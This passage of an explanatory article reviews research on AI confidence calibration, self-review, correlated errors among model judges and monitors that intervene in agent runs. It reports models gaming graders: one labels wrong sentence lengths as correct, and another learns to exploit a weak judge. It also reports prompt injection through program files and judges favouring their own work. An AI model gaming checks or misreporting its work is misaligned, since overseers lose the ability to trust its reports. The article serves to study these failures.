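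Hathidara repeated the training in a second text game, where the agent did get better at distinguishing attempts at the same task, though only in the early steps. This shows that the training method works in another setting, but since the agent was trained separately for each game, it doesn't show that confidence trained in one remains reliable in the other. Results from live training in a third environment, a simulated online shop, were inconclusive because the agent seldom succeeded there.

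### A calibrator that ignores what the agent reports

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, also train on outcomes, but they leave the agent unchanged. Their separate calibrator takes the probabilities the agent assigned to each piece of text it wrote and calculates 48 measurements from them, such as how certain the agent was at the first and last steps, how much its certainty varied within a step, and how it changed between steps. A simple statistical model, trained on past runs that an AI judge marked as right or wrong, combines these measurements into a probability of success. The judge agreed with human experts on 90 to 95 per cent of a sample.

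The calibrator did better than the agent's own stated confidence on tests of varying difficulty. SimpleQA asks factual questions, GPQA asks graduate-level science questions, and HLE, or Humanity's Last Exam, asks very hard questions from many fields:

| Test | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, calibrator | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
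| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| HLE | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

On HLE, the calibrator almost eliminated the calibration error but barely improved discrimination between successes and failures. It had mainly learned how rarely the agent succeeds on such questions.

Zhang and colleagues also trained calibrators on some tests and used them on others without further training. The figures in brackets are for a calibrator trained on the target test itself:

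| Trained on | Used on | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA (factual questions in several steps) | 0.070 (0.082) | 0.732 (0.729) |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 (0.102) | 0.629 (0.706) |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice academic questions) | HLE | 0.504 (0.031) | 0.645 (0.644) |
| Seven tests together | GAIA (tasks that need planning and tools) | 0.118 (0.142) | 0.647 (0.686) |

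The calibrator worked well on a similar test and badly on some different ones. When trained on MMLU-Pro and tested on HLE, it ranked successes above failures as well as a calibrator trained on HLE did, but its probabilities were far too high or too low. A user could still rank answers with it, but would need results from the new task before accepting every answer rated above 90 per cent. Training on seven tests reduced this problem on GAIA, although the calibrator's ability to rank successes above failures there was still modest.

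The method needs access to the agent's text probabilities. It also has the blind spot in the table of four questions. If an agent gives a wrong answer the same steadily high probabilities as a right one, the calibrator has little information to tell them apart.

### How scoring can teach a model to guess

Other parts of training may push a model towards confident answers. Yax and colleagues cite Kalai and colleagues (2025), who argue that training and evaluation reward models for always answering, which encourages them to invent an answer when they lack the information. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) notes that some datasets reward a confident guess more than an admission of uncertainty.

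A test rewards guessing when it scores a wrong answer the same as "I don't know". Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, and gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that can reliably answer 60 of the questions scores 60 if it responds "I don't know" to the other 40. If it guesses instead, it gets about ten of them right and scores about 70. Training that favours higher scores therefore favours guessing, and a leaderboard based on this test would rank the guessing model first.

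If each wrong answer loses a point, the guessing model scores about 40 (60 + 10 − 30), so declining is better. The two strategies score the same when a wrong answer loses a third of a point. This is the rule from the programming contracts, applied to a one-in-four chance of success.

A better scoring rule can teach a model to decline when it gives no option a clearly higher probability than the others, as in question 4 of the earlier table. It would help little on question 2, because a model that puts 97 per cent of its probability on a wrong answer would still answer and lose the point.

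### Training a model to confess

OpenAI tried to remove the incentive to hide failures by rewarding the self-report separately from the work. It trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a "confession" on request after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate model scores the confession for honesty and completeness. That score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so reporting a broken instruction doesn't lower that reward.

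In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes sentences of other lengths but labels them "(12)" and "(18)", which might fool a careless grader. In its confession, it reports that it did not meet the word counts.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, it broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of all cases. The share of failures it left unreported depends on how often it broke instructions: about one in 18 if it did so in 80 per cent of cases, but more than one in five if it did so in 20 per cent. OpenAI says the model could also confess falsely, reporting that it had broken instructions it had followed, but its announcement gives no average rate for this error.

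The scoring model can also make mistakes, so OpenAI deliberately trained the system with a judge that was easy to fool. The system learned to exploit the judge in its main answers, and their true quality fell. Its confessions, scored by an equally weak judge, became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all the failures. OpenAI's explanation is that a truthful account, with evidence, is usually easier to produce than a false one that will convince the judge. This may not hold for a model that is much better at writing convincing falsehoods, and OpenAI calls the work a small-scale proof of concept.

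*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) also tested ways to make models more honest, using models that make statements they represent internally as false. The most effective methods were prompts that encourage honesty and additional training on general examples of honest behaviour.

Honesty training can help only with failures that the model has detected. According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model had not detected. Training rewards the confession separately from the answer, but the same network writes both, so if the model has learned a wrong fact and gives it every time, an honest confession will report that the answer is correct.

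## Does a second AI system check better than the model checks itself?

Even an honest model will vouch for an answer it has learned wrongly, so users often want a separate check on its work. They can choose among four arrangements, which differ in what the checker shares with the system that did the work:

| Checker | What it shares with the system it checks | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, in the same conversation | Its training, its reading of the task and its own earlier answer | Slips that it notices on a second look |
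| A fresh copy of the same model | Its training, including any false beliefs it learned | Mistakes that arose from the conversation |
| A different model | Often similar training text and the same instructions | Mistakes peculiar to the first model |
| A check that is not an AI, such as a test suite or a measured outcome | The specification, and the model's misunderstandings if it wrote the tests | Any fault that changes a tested result |

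A separate reviewer also needs the original requirements. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) examined the documentation of eight tools and found that seven describe a review step. Four of those seven call for a fresh conversation, but only two tools explicitly give the reviewer the original requirements. If a program limits the elevator to 15 degrees and the aircraft needs 20, a reviewer who sees only the program can't know that the limit is wrong.

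### Does a fresh conversation help?

Starting a new conversation can make a model much stricter about its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied ten models that judged code and other actions. In one test, a model wrote a patch and rated how likely it was to be correct. The ratings distinguished correct patches from faulty ones with an AUROC of 0.89 when the model gave them in the same reply as the patch, and 0.92 when it gave them in its next reply. When the same patch appeared in a new conversation, as text supplied by the user, the AUROC was 0.99. In the original conversation, the model's main error was overrating its faulty patches.

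These scores are far higher than those of the coding agents described earlier, but the tasks were different, so the gap between the formats is more informative than the scores. The gap disappeared when one model rated another's patches, which means a developer who tests a reviewer only on other models' work would miss the problem.

The bias also affected security. Khullar and colleagues hid instructions in program files to make models write unsafe code. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve the resulting patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own work. Explicitly telling the model that it had written the patch made little difference, usually less than half a point out of ten. These findings concern ordinary errors of judgement, and a system that deliberately tried to get past its monitor would be harder to catch.

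A fresh conversation made less difference in an experiment with planted errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) used 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, apparently all written by Claude Opus 4.6, with five errors planted in each. Reviewers had to list the errors they found:

| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% |
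| Same model, fresh conversation | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model | 23.9% | 34.2% |

On a score that combines the two columns, none of the other three reviewers differed significantly from the fresh copy, but a second review in the same conversation did significantly worse. Song's earlier *Cross-Context Review* (2026) also concludes that it is "not established" whether a fresh session beats a single self-review. A fresh session may still be worth using, because rereading a finished document often costs less than continuing a long conversation.

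The two studies' results may differ because Khullar and colleagues asked for a score, which a model can inflate, whereas Song asked for a list of specific errors. Song's evidence is also weaker because the study has a single author and no peer review, and because Song could not check the records of the same-model reviews against the models' original output.

### What a different model adds

GPT-5.4 and the fresh copy of Claude found partly different errors. In the first round of reviews, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 (56 + 64 − 35), or 57 per cent. Two fresh Claude reviews together found 64, or 43 per cent.

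The two models' findings still overlapped more than chance would predict. If they had found errors independently, they would have had about 24 in common and found about 96 in total. Some errors were evidently easier than others for both models to find.

Part of the gain may also come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. On the 29 documents that allowed the comparison, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. That difference could be due to chance. The first round was one of the most favourable, since Claude found only 37 and 29 errors in the other two rounds.

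A different model can add its own mistakes. The GPT and Gemini reviewers reported 1,995 findings that matched no planted error. Using a keyword search, Song found 136 among these in which the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool did not exist. Reviewers may do this because their training text doesn't cover the feature.

### How often do models make the same mistake?

Two models can correct each other only where they make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both had answered wrongly and counted how often both had chosen the same wrong option:

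| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Random choice is a low standard, because some wrong options would tempt almost anyone. But models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on more than 99.8 per cent of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

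Models can agree on wrong answers even more often when the questions are specialised. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but a vote can't show which one.

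Copies of one model provide even less variety. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small Qwen model judged 46.3 per cent of cases correctly on its own and 48.2 per cent when five copies voted. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gave each copy a different strategy for competition mathematics, such as working backwards, but this did not solve the problem.

### A vote among three models

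Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much is gained by having leading models vote. They showed 400 pairs of answers to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 and asked which answer in each pair was better. The models were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. A correlation of 0 would mean that one model's errors gave no information about another's, and 1 would mean that the models always erred together.

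To see what this does to a vote, suppose each model is wrong on 8 per cent of cases. If the errors are independent, at least two of the three are wrong with probability

3 × 0.08² × 0.92 + 0.08³ ≈ 0.018

A simple way to represent a correlation of 0.56 is to assume that the three models act as one on 56 per cent of cases and err independently on the rest. In 1,000 cases, the results would be:

| Result | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
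|---|---|---|
| All three right | 779 | 858 |
| Two right, one wrong | 203 | 89 |
| One right, two wrong | 18 | 8 |
| All three wrong | 0.5 | 45 |
| Majority wrong | 18 | 53 |

A single model would be wrong on 80 cases. Voting cuts this to 18 if errors are independent, but only to 53 if they are correlated. The beta factor, used earlier for aircraft channels, is 56 per cent here instead of 5. Separately written programs also failed together in Knight and Leveson's experiment, but voting helped much more there.

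Unanimity is also much weaker evidence when the models' errors are correlated. A unanimous verdict would be wrong about once in 1,500 cases with independent errors, but once in 20 with correlated errors. Suppose a person reviews every case on which the models disagree. With independent errors, the person sees 221 cases and can correct nearly all of the majority's mistakes. With correlated errors, the person sees 97 cases and can correct only 8 of the 53 mistakes, because all the models make the other 45.

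In Hossain and colleagues' study, the models' actual vote was right on 93.3 per cent of the pairs, about the same as the best single model. On 300 pairs from another dataset, the vote scored 68 per cent, below the three models' average of 71 per cent.

Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to classify how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from the other or contradicts it. The correct label was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The panel was right on 72.0 per cent of 1,000 items, and the best single model on 71.8 per cent. If the models' votes had been independent, the panel would have been expected to get about 94 per cent right. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9 per cent of the time.

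Kohli expresses the loss as an effective number of independent votes. For *n* models with an average error correlation ρ, it is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Nine models whose errors have a correlation of 0.391 count as about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation would never raise the number above 2.6. Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements with the human majority, but Kohli estimates that shared difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explains only about 7 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent voters.

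Mixing strong and weak models makes their errors more independent, but it can make the vote less accurate. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of leading models and small open ones had a correlation of 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8. The eleven-model panel was right on 91.5 per cent of the pairs, compared with 90.0 per cent for the six leading models alone and 93.3 per cent for the three models above.

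A user can also change how many votes a panel requires. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses votes from 28 models to choose the threshold when a false approval and a false rejection are not equally harmful. This helps a user decide which error to reduce, but no threshold can catch a mistake that every model makes.

### Do models favour their own work?

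A model may also give its own answers better marks than they deserve, or prefer them to other models' answers. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. If those models rate Claude's contribution too generously, the 26 per cent is too high. The increase since February would be more reliable, provided that the raters and their bias stayed the same.

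Self-preference is difficult to measure because a model may choose its own answer for a good reason, such as the answer being better. A model that got a mathematics problem wrong will also probably prefer the same wrong answer when it judges, even if another model wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrected the usual measure and found that much of the effect disappeared. On one set of mathematics problems, the effect fell from 29.4 to 4.4 per cent for a large Llama model and was no longer statistically significant. For a small Qwen model, it fell from 46.6 to 18.9 per cent, so a real preference seems to have remained.

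The preference can also extend to related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tested four model families and found that judges in all four favoured their own family. Much of this effect was related to the probability the judge assigned to the text. Replacing a model with another from the same company may therefore not remove the bias.

Hiding authorship removes only some of the effect. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models judge sets of story requirements that models had picked from a common list, so that the sets would not differ in writing style. Without labels, the models did not favour their own selections. They scored a selection higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true.

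In ordinary text, wording can reveal the author. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced models' preference for their own text. When they removed the differences in style more thoroughly, the preference came back. They suggest that a model can also recognise its own work by features of the content, which rewording does not hide.

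Labels mattered in Chae and colleagues' experiment but hardly at all in Khullar and colleagues' study of code, possibly because a judge can look for faults in code but has little besides the label to use when judging a list of story requirements. Removing labels is a sensible precaution because it takes almost no effort, but it doesn't make the judge independent.

### Asking for bugs instead of a score

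The study of overconfident coding agents found that telling a reviewer to look for bugs lowers inflated estimates of success but doesn't clearly help it separate good patches from bad ones. The main benefit is that someone can check a specific bug report. If the reviewer reports that the program crashes when a file is empty, the user can test it with an empty file, whereas they can only trust or ignore an estimate that the patch has an 85 per cent chance of working.

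The reviewers also produced many doubtful findings. On average, GPT-5.4 found about two of the five planted errors in each of Song's documents and listed about five other findings. Some of those may have been real errors that nobody had planted, but a person would still have to check them. The reviewers' severity ratings were a weak guide to which findings to check first. The GPT and Gemini reviewers gave a major or critical rating to 70 per cent of the findings that matched a planted error and 55 per cent of those that did not.

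A review that finds nothing is weak evidence that the work is sound. Suppose that half of all patches contain one bug, and that a reviewer finds 40 per cent of the bugs and raises no false alarms. Out of 1,000 patches, the reviewer passes all 500 that have no bug and 300 of the 500 that have one. A patch that passes therefore still has a 37.5 per cent chance of containing a bug (300 of 800).

A test that runs the program doesn't depend on any model's judgment of the program, but it covers only the situations its author thought of. A model that gets the task wrong, for example by using the wrong elevator limit, may repeat the error in the tests it writes. Requirements from a person, or measurements of how the aircraft responds, can reveal the error.

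Such checks can be slow or expensive, so it makes sense to use them where models are most likely to be wrong together. *JuryProbe* (2026) does this for factual claims. It estimates which of a panel's approvals are likely to reflect a shared error, and checks those claims against evidence.

### Why accurate warnings can make an agent worse

A good reviewer improves the result only if the system responds usefully to its warnings. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model as a critic that watched agents and predicted whether each attempt would fail. On tasks outside its training, the critic's AUROC was 0.94. When it estimated more than a 60 per cent chance of failure, the system either undid the last action and let the agent try again, or kept the action and added a warning.

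The table gives the agents' success rates on factual questions that needed several steps:

| Agent | No intervention | Undo and retry | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 67.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 34.7% |

Neither intervention helped any of the three agents, and both made MiniMax's results much worse. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, in runs where the agent would have succeeded at once. Typically, the agent had the correct answer, but the system undid its action. The agent then abandoned the answer and started an unnecessary search, which triggered more interventions. It often failed to recover even when it had many steps left.

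These were false fault reports, but removing them would not have helped much. Vasudev and colleagues estimated that intervening only in runs that were going to fail would have raised MiniMax's success rate from 64 to just 68 per cent, because the agent could seldom use the second chance. Letting it make two complete attempts and always choosing the better one would have raised the rate to 75 per cent, although no real judge chooses perfectly.

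Whether an intervention helps depends on three numbers. Let *p* be the share of runs that would fail without it, *r* the share of those that it rescues, and *d* the share of otherwise successful runs that it breaks. The success rate changes by

*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*

The intervention therefore helps when *p* is greater than *d* / (*r* + *d*). In a small trial on a text game about household tasks, Qwen failed 89 per cent of the time. Undoing its actions rescued about 12 per cent of the runs that would have failed and broke about 56 per cent of those that would have succeeded. In 1,000 runs, the intervention would rescue about 107 and break about 62, for 45 more successes overall. If an agent failed only half the time and the other two rates stayed the same, the intervention would rescue 60 runs and break 280.

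Vasudev and colleagues recommend a trial of 50 to 100 tasks before developers switch on such a system. They estimated *d* from very few successful runs in their own trial, so a cautious developer would want more data or a wide margin. In the full test of 202 household tasks, Qwen's success rate rose from 5.8 to 8.6 per cent when the system added warnings.

### Same warning, different remedy

A warning can be accurate without showing what to do. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) argue that a monitor should predict both how likely the agent is to fail without an intervention and how much the intervention would improve the outcome.

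Suppose a monitor puts an agent's risk of failure at 82 per cent in each of two situations. In situation A, the estimate is right. The agent is confused, and a stronger model would succeed 90 per cent of the time. In situation B, the agent has already destroyed an object it needs, so no model can succeed and the real risk is 100 per cent. Let success be worth 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, and let a handover to the stronger model cost 0.05. The average value of each choice is:

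| Situation | Continue | Hand over | Quit | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.64 | 0.75 | 0 | Hand over |
| B | −1 | −1.05 | 0 | Quit |

The monitor gives the same warning in both situations, so its score can't show whether to hand over control or quit. The jammed elevator hinge described earlier has the same effect as situation B, since a replacement computer can't move the elevator either. Runtime assurance avoids part of this problem because it switches control while the backup can still recover.

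Recalibrating the score doesn't help, because it doesn't separate cases where handing over is best from cases where quitting is best. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the household game by replaying the agents' runs up to a chosen point and trying each option from there. When the monitor's failure score was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46 per cent of cases and quitting in 48 per cent. In a separate test, correcting the agent's confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve decisions based on it.

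When Zhang and colleagues trained the monitor to predict the value of handing over instead of whether the agent would fail, the average loss compared with the best available choice fell from 0.51 to 0.09. They kept the monitor's inputs and type of model the same.

They then tried live handovers to GPT-5.4 on 300 new household tasks:

| Rule for handing over | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed |
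|---|---|---|
| High risk of failure | 48% | 37% |
| Trained on the results of each option | 35% | 45% |
| Always | 100% | 40% |

The system trained on the results of each option did best with fewer handovers. It could also quit a task, and the study doesn't separate the benefit of quitting at the right time from the benefit of better handovers. Under the study's scoring, it did only slightly better than quitting every task at the start would have. The gains were also small on mathematics and factual questions, where the only intervention was to have the same model check its work and answer again.

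The training method needs situations that developers can replay several times, with a different choice each time. That is easy in a text game and possible for many software tasks, but an agent that has sent an email or made a payment can't go back and try the alternative.
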